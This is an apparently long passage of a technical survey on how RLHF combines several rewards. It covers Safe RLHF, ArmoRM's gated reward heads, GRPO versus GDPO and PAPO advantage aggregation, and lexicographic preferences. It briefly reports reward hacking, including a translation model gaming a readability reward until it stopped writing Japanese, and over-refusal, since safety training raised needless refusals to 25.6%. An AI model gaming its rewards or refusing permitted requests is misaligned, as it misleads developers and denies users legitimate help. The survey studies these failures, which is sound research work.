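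A developer can also count only the worst tenth of costs, so that making safe responses even safer doesn't count. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, 7% of responses were still harmful, according to the cost model, after Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 on the average cost. Counting only the worst tenth reduced this to 3%, with some loss of helpfulness. Two of the seven versions tested did no better than Safe RLHF.

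These methods limit compensation, but even full dominance would not protect each person. Suppose the reference model's responses have a cost of +5 for one person and −5 for another, and the new model's responses reverse the two. The distributions are identical, so a comparison by rank cannot detect that the harm has moved from the first person to the second.

RePO, the method of Peng and colleagues, deals more directly with credit from safe responses. It counts only the part of each response's cost above zero:

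$$R(x,y)-\lambda\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}.$$

In the example with 90% of costs at −1 and 10% at +9, the average is now 0.9 instead of 0, and making the harmless responses safer does not change it. The multiplier never falls, and it keeps rising while any sampled responses are harmful, until it reaches a cap.

Safe responses therefore cannot offset harmful ones. With no cap on λ and perfect training, RePO would also exclude every harmful response that the model could avoid. With a cap, harm can still be offset in two ways. Reducing one person's harm from 8 to 4 can offset raising another's from 1 to 5, because the total penalty stays the same. A high reward can also offset a response's own harm. If λ is capped at 5, a response with a harm score of 2 beats a harmless one whenever its reward is more than 10 points higher.

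## ArmoRM and reward models with many heads

Safe RLHF combines 14 kinds of harm into one cost score, so a developer cannot tell from the score which kind a response involves. One remedy is to give the reward model several outputs, called reward heads, which each score one attribute. The heads share one underlying network, so adding more of them takes little extra computation. In June 2024, Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced ArmoRM, which has 19 heads, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. A second, much smaller network sets the weight of each head's score for a given prompt.

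### Nineteen ratings and a correction for length

ArmoRM's heads learn from ratings, which, unlike comparisons, record how far apart two responses are. The team froze an existing reward model trained on comparisons and, for each attribute, fitted a linear formula that predicts the attribute's ratings from the model's internal representation of the prompt and response.

The ratings come from eight datasets. In one, about 200 people in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, GPT-4 rated honesty, truthfulness and three other attributes. A third records only whether a response is safe. The team rescaled all the ratings to a 0–1 scale, with "unsafe" as 0 and "safe" as 1. It kept similar attributes separate when different judges had rated them, so ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness. It has no head for privacy. Honesty and safety ratings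 come from different datasets, and neither shows how much honesty is worth a given amount of safety.

Most heads turned out to favour long responses. To correct this, the team subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

ArmoRM chooses each λ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. The correction is right only on average. An answer that is long because it includes a necessary warning loses as many points as an equally long answer full of padding.

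### A gate that sets the weights

The small second network, called a gating network or gate, takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights. They are all positive and add up to one. The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y),$$

where g_i(x) is the weight of head i for prompt x. The weights do not depend on the response, so for any one prompt ArmoRM computes an ordinary weighted sum. One point from head j is worth g_j/g_i points from head i. Like any weighted sum, it would never select the compromise reply about the silent friend.

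These exchange rates came from training, and nobody chose them directly. The team trained the gate on about a million overall comparisons from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss and keeping the heads fixed. One of the datasets is HH-RLHF, in which no rater weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The gate can partly make up for this because prompts that invite harm usually differ from ordinary ones, but its weights still depend on which datasets the team included.

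Suppose a reward model has three heads, for helpfulness, honesty and safety. One user has forgotten the passcode to their own phone and asks how to get in. Another wants to get into a partner's phone unnoticed. The model scores the same two responses for each prompt. One explains how to bypass the lock, and the other explains how an owner can reset the phone through the manufacturer. The gate weights helpfulness, honesty and safety at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first prompt, and at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second.

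| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Total, own phone | Total, partner's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the lock | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reset through manufacturer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The ranking reverses although no head's score has changed. (Real heads also take the prompt as input, so their scores would probably change too.) A point of safety is worth a seventh of a point of helpfulness for the first prompt and three points for the second. This partly answers Wiggins's complaint that values have no general rate of exchange, since the gate can learn a different rate for each prompt.

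Helpfulness can make up for lower safety even on the second prompt. A third response that scored 0.8 on safety and 0.9 on the other two heads would total 0.84 and beat the manufacturer's reset, which is safer. Larger losses of safety are harder to offset. If scores stay between 0 and 1, a fall in safety from 1 to 0 lowers the total on the second prompt by 0.6, more than the 0.4 that the other two heads can add. On the first prompt, the same fall lowers the total by only 0.1.

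The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so ArmoRM is weak at scoring dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. Llama 2-Chat had a similar weakness on untagged prompts, but its threshold still caught replies with very low safety scores, and ArmoRM has no threshold. ArmoRM also cannot mark two responses as incomparable, because it gives each one a single total.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, while a single-score model of the same size scored 83.6. On the safety portion, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the single-score model 87.8. ArmoRM was also trained on more data, so its heads may not explain the whole gain. Newer single-score models are more accurate. Jia and colleagues compared reward models on four later benchmarks, and ArmoRM averaged 63.4, while the best open single-score model, also with 8 billion parameters,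 averaged 84.3. A reward model evidently doesn't need labelled heads to be accurate, so the reason to use them has to be what developers can do with the separate scores.

### Whether the heads measure different things

A separate honesty score is useful only if it measures honesty, and ArmoRM's may not. A judge who likes a response may rate it highly on everything, and ArmoRM's heads all share a network trained to predict overall preference. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that most heads correlate strongly with verbosity, but they don't report correlations between pairs such as honesty and helpfulness.

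Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, tested this more directly on a model with five heads. The heads score accuracy (facts), compliance (instructions), clarity (presentation), coverage (completeness) and fidelity (keeping to the tone and setting of the request). They learned from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 by two language models. For the test, one of those models edited 200 good responses to damage one quality at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far each head's average score fell.

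| Quality damaged | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For each type of edit, the head for the damaged quality fell the most, and the team concludes that the heads are "causally faithful". But all five heads fell furthest when the edit damaged clarity. The accuracy head dropped four times as far for unclear writing as for factual errors, so a developer looking for a false statement behind a low accuracy score might well find only unclear writing.

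The clarity edits may have been more severe, or may have made some facts hard to recognize. In a second analysis, the team removed from each head's score, and from the matching rating, whatever the other four dimensions could predict. For each head, the two remainders still correlated, at between 0.59 and 0.79. This also suggests that each head measures something distinct, though all of them seem to partly reflect overall quality.

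Some developers strengthen the shared part deliberately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train attribute heads together with a head for overall preference, so that both kinds of training shape the same network. They prove that, on certain assumptions, the average attribute score has a lower bound that rises with the overall score:

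$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r_{\text{overall}}(x,y)-\varepsilon.$$

Here K is the number of attributes, and c and ε are constants. The main assumption is that attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise and fall with overall preference. The bound applies only to the average, so a response with a high overall score could still score badly for honesty. If ε is large, the bound is weak even for the average.

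Joint training made the attribute heads much better at predicting which response people prefer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the better response on RewardBench got the higher average score from these heads 79.9% of the time, up from 66.0%. On the safety portion, the figure rose from 54.3% to 83.6%, although the heads were trained on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, not safety. Better internal representations could explain this, since a correct answer to a dangerous request may be a refusal. The attribute heads may instead have learned to measure overall preference, which depends partly on safety. Accuracy at predicting preferences cannot distinguish these explanations, because a "verbosity" head that ignored length and measured general quality would also do well.

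Another way to test whether heads differ is to change their weights and see whether the rankings change. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, using reward models whose unlabeled heads learn from comparisons alone. Under conventional training, the heads' judgments had an average correlation of 0.594, and the gate weighted them almost equally on every prompt. When the team added penalties for agreement between heads and for spreading weight over many heads, the correlation fell to 0.010 and overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

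They then tried to adapt several models to seven preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples to refit only the weights. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points for the model with distinct heads and by 9.6 points for the conventional one. ArmoRM gained 0.6 points, and its accuracy did not change on five of the seven preferences. On humour, it chose the desired response 14% of the time before and after refitting.

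ArmoRM may have failed because it has no head for humour, or because this refitting method works poorly on it. But it has heads for truthfulness and correctness, and its accuracy on a preference for factual accuracy did not change either, though at 82% it had less room to improve. Changing ArmoRM's weights may therefore not change its priorities in the way a developer wants.

### Averages, entropy and rubrics

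Multi-Head ProbeRM has no gate. Its final score is the average of its five heads, so a point of accuracy always counts as much as a point of clarity. A response that scores 1, the lowest score, on accuracy and 5 on everything else averages 4.2 and beats a response that scores 4 on all five. Scores this uneven may be rare in practice because the heads tend to move together, but that protects accuracy only by making its score less distinct from the others.

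With a separate head for each of five ratings, the smaller of two versions averaged 66.0% across four benchmarks and the larger 68.1%. A single output trained on the average of the same ratings reached 65.9% and 67.0%. Separate heads added 0.2 and 1.1 points. The gain is small, but it means a developer can have the five scores without giving up accuracy.

Other systems weight some heads more than others without learning a gate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose ENCORE, which derives each weight from how widely a head's ratings are spread. They selected ten safety rules, including respect for privacy and the avoidance of discrimination, and had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. They then calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest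 if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with τ normally set to 2. A rule with higher entropy gets less weight.

ENCORE is based on the finding that the higher a rule's entropy, the less often its ratings favoured the response people had preferred, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.84 on two datasets. ENCORE scored 88.5% on the safety portion of RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's and 82.7% for a comparable single-score model. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of test questions.

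The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than its results. Li and colleagues argue that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing, and in their theorem they treat a rule with maximum entropy as one that does not rate better responses higher. But ratings can also be evenly spread because the responses differ. Suppose half the responses in a dataset reveal someone's private information, and a privacy rule correctly rates those 0 and the rest 1. The privacy rule has an entropy of 0.69. Another rule, which 99% of responses satisfy, has an entropy of 0.06 and gets about 38% more weight, although it tells far fewer responses apart.

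ENCORE therefore discounts values on which ratings are spread out, but the spread is across different responses that one language model rated. ENCORE never measures disagreement between people about the same response, so a value that divides people could have low entropy if the model rated it confidently. Dissenters can still lose influence indirectly, since Li and colleagues call a rule reliable when it predicts the choices in the preference data.

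One rule with widely spread ratings is about whether a response condemns violence. Most conversations have nothing to do with violence, so a middling rating may mean only that the subject didn't come up. Giving the rule less weight makes sense for those conversations, but ENCORE uses the same weights for every prompt, so the rule also counts for less when somebody asks how to hurt a neighbour. ArmoRM's gate could raise the rule's weight for that prompt.

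A rubric, or written list of criteria, allows the weights to vary even more. In the Open Rubric System, described earlier as a weighted average of verdicts from −2 to 2, a language model first identifies how two responses differ and then writes criteria and weights for that pair, following a standing set of principles. Two pairs of responses to the same prompt can therefore have different exchange rates. For reinforcement learning, the system compares each response with one drawn at random from the same group and calculates

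$$R=s+\gamma\sum_c \varphi_c,$$

where s is the weighted average of the verdicts. Each φ is +1 if the response passes a check that a program can make, such as a word limit, and −1 if it fails. Failing one check costs 2γ points, and s can vary by at most 4, so better writing can make up for a failed check unless γ is at least 2. The system can also treat a check as an absolute requirement, which removes the compensation.

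In its benchmark tests, the system runs each comparison in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. A conflict shows only that the order influenced the judge, not that the responses can't be ranked. The "Same" label groups doubtful cases with equal ones and doesn't identify incomparable responses.

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the Open Rubric System averaged 82.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for a single-score model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million comparisons. A chat model that Jia and colleagues trained using a much larger judge averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 after training on a scalar reward model. Replacing the refined principles with the first draft lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 90.7% to 85.4%, so editing the text changes the judgments.

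### Separate scores, one total

A reward model with many heads is easier to debug and audit than one that gives a single opaque score. If an assistant starts giving unsafe advice, a developer can check whether the safety head scored that advice too highly or the gate gave the head too little weight. The developer can then get better safety ratings in the first case or change the weights in the second. An auditor can also calculate how much each head contributed to a decision. In Multi-Head ProbeRM, each head contributes a fifth of its score.

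The evidence that heads are correlated weakens this case but doesn't defeat it. If a low accuracy score mostly reflects muddled writing, a developer will try to fix the wrong fault, and changing the weights does little if the heads agree about nearly everything. Experiments by Wang, Mu and colleagues suggest that much of the correlation comes from how developers train the heads, since penalizing agreement produced distinct heads while lowering accuracy by one to three points. However, those heads have no labels. For the models trained on real-world data, the team had a language model describe each head afterwards, based on the prompts where it counted most.

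More distinct heads would not remove the other objection, that some gain on one head can offset some loss on any other as long as every weight is positive. Reinforcement learning on the total then rewards a response that is slightly less safe and much more helpful, even if the separate scores clearly show the tradeoff.

A developer could use the same heads to rule out some trade-offs between values, for example by rejecting any response with a safety score below 0.4 before combining the scores. In the phone example, this would exclude the instructions for bypassing the lock, whatever weights the gate assigned. It would also exclude them for the owner who forgot a passcode, unless the safety head gave them at least 0.4 for that prompt. A minimum score therefore makes the accuracy of a single head matter much more.

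## Merging several rewards in current reinforcement learning

ArmoRM merges its heads' scores into one total before any chat model trains on them, and so does the reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026), which has separate heads for helpfulness and safety. A developer can also wait to merge the rewards until the training update, the step that makes some responses more likely and others less. Several teams have studied this step since 2025 and found that a reward's influence can differ greatly from the weight the developer assigned it.

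### How different rewards produce the same advantage

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If there are n rewards, developers usually add them up first and compute the advantage from the totals:

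$$R_j=r_{1,j}+\dots+r_{n,j},\qquad A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that adding rewards together before normalizing them discards information. Suppose a model writes two replies, and each gets one yes/no reward for being helpful and another for protecting privacy. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. A reply that is better than the other on both values therefore gets no more credit than one that is better on a single value.

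GDPO normalizes each reward separately, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation, and then adds the results. (A further normalization across the whole batch of prompts keeps the numbers in a stable range.)

| Totals of the two replies | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
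| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The problem arises with continuous rewards as well as yes/no rewards. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that when GRPO adds continuous rewards before computing advantages, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, given the other responses in the group. Two responses in the same group with the same total therefore get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ.

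GDPO separates more cases than GRPO, but it still ends with one number per response, and its extra distinctions disappear when two values conflict completely. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each response has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward taken alone. But the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

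Normalizing each reward separately also discards information about the size of the differences between replies. Suppose one reply scores 0.1 for privacy and 0.51 for helpfulness, and a second scores 0.9 and 0.50. With only two replies, any two different scores are normalized to +0.71 and −0.71, so a serious breach of privacy and a trivial gain in helpfulness cancel out. Adding the raw scores would have favoured the second reply. Larger groups make this less extreme, but the size of a difference still counts only relative to the other differences in its group.

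### Influence depends on spread

A reward that varies a lot can dominate one that varies little, even if both have the same weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

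Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. Under GRPO, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalized each reward before adding the two, as GDPO later did, the figure rose to 68.8%.

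Separate normalization gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence, but it also makes the exchange rate between them depend on what the model happened to write. With weights w and standard deviations σ, one point of reward i is worth

$$\frac{w_i/\sigma_i}{w_j/\sigma_j}$$

points of reward j within a group. In a group of eight replies with a yes/no privacy reward, a breach counts about 1.5 times as much if one reply commits it as it does if four replies do. The developer wrote the same weight in both cases.

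Preserving more distinctions may also matter less than it seems. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward but changes what GRPO divides by, so that a reward measured in large numbers no longer dominates the scaling. In the example with two replies, its formula gives ±0.5 for all three pairs of totals, so the differences between the pairs are lost again. Yet models trained with CorrGRPO passed more coding tests on average than those trained with GDPO at each of four model sizes. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, the averages were 51.5% for CorrGRPO, 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

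### When a larger weight is not enough

GDPO outperformed GRPO in most of the GDPO paper's own experiments. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. The paper's finding about reward weights is more useful to developers who want to prioritize some rewards over others.

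Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In a related run with a smaller model, it reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. The team tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by no more than 1.3 percentage points on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit.

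GRPO's formula suggests one reason. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the correctness reward is the same for all of them and only length varies. The weight on length then appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction, and cancels. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains search agents with a bonus for finding relevant documents, likewise notes that the bonus drives learning in groups whose answers otherwise score the same. This is a serious flaw for moral values. If every sampled reply violates somebody's privacy equally, GRPO trains the model toward the most helpful violation, and does so just as strongly when the weight on helpfulness is tiny as when it is large.

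Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one worked better. The model then earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones earn no extra reward.

| Training on the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
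| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gain was smaller on most of the other benchmarks, and two of them had no gain. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects with the conditioned reward.

Conditioning resembles Llama 2-Chat's threshold, since one score counts only if another is high enough. When brevity is rewarded only in correct answers, a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one. But training responds to average reward, so the model need not always maximize the more important reward first, contrary to what Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with short answers and 80% with long ones. With both weights at 1, short answers earn an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and long ones 0.8, so training favours short answers even though they are correct less often.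 Long answers earn more on average only if the weight on length is below one third.

Another way to limit compensation is to cap the secondary reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* adds a search bonus of at most 0.25 to an answer score between 0 and 1, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. A slightly worse answer with a large bonus can still outscore a better answer without one.

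Weights also cause problems outside mathematics. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tripling the weight on one of three qualities gave worse results on all three than equal weights did. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies rewards for quality, diversity and originality instead of adding them. Retraining with more emphasis on quality hardly changed the balance between quality and creativity. A developer therefore cannot assume that doubling a value's weight doubles its priority, though weights may still work in some cases.

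### Priority inversion and PAPO

Even if two rewards are equally easy, a large secondary advantage can outweigh a small primary one. Yuan, Diao and colleagues call this advantage priority inversion in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026). For example, if a reply's safety advantage is −0.5 and its helpfulness advantage is +1.5, the sum is +1.0, so training encourages the reply even though it is less safe than average. Lowering the weight on helpfulness makes this rarer but cannot rule it out.

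Their method, PAPO, treats agreement and conflict differently. Let P be the primary advantage, S the secondary one and α the secondary weight. If the two have the same sign, or either is zero, PAPO adds them as usual. If their signs conflict, it uses

$$A=P\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha|S|}{|P|}\right)\right],$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The tanh function rises from 0 toward 1 without reaching it, so the bracket is always positive and A keeps the sign of P. The secondary advantage can shrink the primary one almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. PAPO then subtracts the group's mean from these values and divides by their standard deviation.

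Yuan, Diao and colleagues prove that a response with a positive primary advantage always ranks above one with a negative primary advantage. This guarantee is narrower than strict priority, which would also rank two above-average responses by the primary value first. In PAPO, a more helpful response can still rank above a safer one when both are safer than average.

The last normalization creates another gap. Suppose privacy is the primary value, α is 1, and an assistant writes four replies to the worried user whose friend has gone silent.

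| Reply | Privacy score | Helpfulness score | Privacy advantage | Helpfulness advantage | Sum | PAPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the accounts | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.16 | 0.00 | −1.16 | −1.47 |
| Locate the phone | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.39 | +1.36 | +0.97 | +0.26 |
| Ask an acquaintance | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.39 | −0.34 | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| Decline | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.16 | −1.02 | +0.14 | +0.77 |

The reply about secretly locating the friend's phone ranks first under addition and third under PAPO, below both replies that protect privacy better than average, as the proof requires. But its final advantage under PAPO is positive, so training still encourages it, whereas training on privacy alone would have discouraged it. Yuan, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the final step can change an advantage's sign, but they attribute this to a shift in the common reference point rather than to the secondary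 value overturning the primary one. In this group, however, the reply avoids a penalty because its helpfulness had already shrunk its negative privacy advantage almost to zero.

The proof also does not cover groups in which every primary advantage is zero. If all the replies violate privacy equally, PAPO trains on helpfulness alone. A conditioned reward avoids this because it applies a fixed standard to each reply instead of comparing the replies with one another.

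Yuan, Diao and colleagues used PAPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model with correctness as the primary reward and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the secondary one. The model's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 59.9%, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% before training. It kept 87.6% of its answers within the limit, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) follows a similar principle, using quality to determine whether to encourage a response and length to determine only how strongly. On two models, its method preserved 102% and 98% of the improvement from training on quality alone, while an earlier method of length control preserved 76% and 70%.

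A smaller set of PAPO experiments made safety primary and helpfulness secondary. The team trained two models that read text and images, scored the two values separately, and replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with PAPO's rule. Safety improved on both models while helpfulness stayed high. On Qwen2-VL-7B, PAPO had the best safety scores of any method on both test sets, which cover privacy violations and many other harms. These results are the most direct evidence that PAPO works for a moral priority. However, these runs computed advantages for each token, so the proof applies only to the order of tokens within a batch and does not guarantee that a safer reply as a whole ranks above a more harmful one.

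### Leaving out the conflicts

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, discards responses on which the rewards conflict. In the strict version, the model does not train on any response that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. In the table of four replies, only opening the accounts would remain, so the model would learn to avoid that reply but would learn nothing about how to choose among the other three.

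The team tested this with separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two scores averaged 5.70, compared with 5.60 for GDPO and 5.43 for GRPO. The same reward models provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the gain may partly come from exploiting those models' errors more effectively. Conflicts between usefulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training, but in tool use, conflicts between correctness and length soon became rare on some models.

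The filter, like the Pareto front, does not distinguish hard choices from obvious ones, even though excluding conflicted responses from training is a little like recognizing that neither option is better. The filter also applies only during training, and the finished model still has to answer users whose requests put the two values in conflict.

### One score, one direction

Wang and Huang (2026) argue more generally, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, that merging rewards loses control over most of what a developer cares about. They represent the quality of a response as a list of many separate qualities. They argue that a single score lets training improve a response only in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Changes at right angles to that direction leave the score the same, so training does not control them.

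This is true of small changes at any one point, but "uncontrolled" is too strong. The direction can vary from response to response, and a score that peaks at one combination of qualities controls all of them at once. InstructGPT became more truthful and better at following instructions while training on a single score. But training doesn't favor one response over another when their scores are equal, and Ye and colleagues prove this for GRPO.

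The paper's account of weights is more useful. Let w be the weight a developer truly places on a quality, r its weight in the reward, and λ the share of the model's behaviour that the reward drives. The weight the model acts on is

$$\tilde w=\lambda r+(1-\lambda)w,$$

with r at zero for a quality the reward leaves out. Suppose the developer values user satisfaction, accuracy and privacy equally, at 1 each. The reward gives satisfaction 1.5 and accuracy 0.5, and does not measure privacy. If λ is 0.5, the model acts on weights of 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5. It gives up privacy for satisfaction as if satisfaction mattered 2.5 times as much, a rate that appears nowhere in the developer's instructions.

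Wang and Huang call the ratio of the acted-on weight to the true one a distortion index, and propose computing it before release to find the most neglected qualities. Their simple model assumes a fixed budget of effort with diminishing returns, and they acknowledge that neglect does less harm to a quality that tends to improve along with a measured one. It also leaves out spread and difficulty, which the experiments with GRPO and GDPO show can further shift the exchange rate between values. A developer can learn a trained model's exchange rate between two values better by testing it on cases where they conflict than by reading the weights in the training code.

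### From length limits to moral values

Most of these experiments concern correctness, format and length. The arithmetic is the same for any reward, so privacy and helpfulness can cancel just as correctness and length can. The success rates are less certain to carry over, because a program can check a token count exactly, whereas a privacy score comes from a model that makes mistakes. Almost everyone also agrees that a correct answer matters more than a short one, but there is no such agreement about honesty and kindness, so someone would have to decide which is primary before PAPO could protect that priority.

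The important reward may also be the easy one to earn. In mathematics it is the hard one, but safety is often easy because a model can earn the reward by refusing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report that GRPO training for safety cut one model's harmful responses on a standard test from 52% to 19%, but raised its needless refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%. If the helpfulness reward were conditional on safety, the model would earn nothing for harmful help, but it could still earn the full safety reward by refusing.

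Relative scoring also causes a problem for values that involve a minimum standard. Chen and colleagues point out that when the safety reward is yes or no, a group of entirely unsafe responses produces advantages of zero, just as a group of entirely safe ones does. In their first tests, half the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe. If a model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, only about a third of such groups will contain a safe response to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore added written examples of safe responses. Together with other changes, this reduced one model's average safety error from 22.6% to 1.7%, while plain GRPO raised it to 24.9%.

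Finer scores help only partly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues designed OpenAI's safe-completion reward to penalize unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. If a developer used such a reward with GRPO, a group of replies that were all harmful would no longer tie, but the least harmful would get a positive advantage. Training would then make that reply more likely, even though the developer would never want the assistant to give it.

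## Lexicographic reinforcement learning and ranked utility heads

PAPO can still rank a more helpful reply above a safer one when both are safer than average. A lexicographic order with safety first prevents this. It compares options by the first value and uses the second only to break exact ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first.

In the case of the worried user whose friend has gone silent, opening the accounts scored (10, 0) on usefulness and privacy, the compromise scored (4, 4), and declining to help scored (0, 10). Under a lexicographic order, declining ranks highest if privacy comes first, and opening the accounts ranks highest if usefulness does. The compromise loses either way, as it does under a weighted sum.

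### Preferences without Continuity

In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out how to represent preferences that satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but may violate Continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy those three axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome o a list of d numbers, u(o), such that

$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_o p(o)\,u(o)\;\ge_{\text{lex}}\;\sum_o q(o)\,u(o).$$

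The chooser averages each entry of the list over a gamble's outcomes, weighted by probability, and then compares the averages in order. If Continuity also holds, one number is enough; this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

These numbers can be changed in more ways than ordinary utilities without changing the preferences they represent. Suppose the first entry measures safety and the second usefulness. Adding 1,000 times the safety entry to the usefulness entry changes no comparison, because the second entry matters only when safety is tied, but adding even a millionth of the usefulness entry to the safety entry would change some comparisons. The preferences therefore contain no exchange rate between the two values.

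Hausner's theorem leaves the number of entries open, but Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case where two are enough. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble that might produce it is worse than every gamble that can't. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the unsafe outcome gets the pair (−1, 0) and each safe outcome gets (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility. A gamble's average first entry is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The chooser therefore picks the gamble least likely to produce that outcome and uses expected utility only to break ties.

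This two-number version treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. A developer who classed both a nerve agent and a leaked phone number as unsafe would get a system that ranked them equally. A longer list of numbers can rank one as worse than the other.

To extend the theorem to a sequence of decisions, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. It says that past events do not affect preferences about the future, except that after some events nothing later matters at all. The value of an event e followed by a history τ is then

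$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

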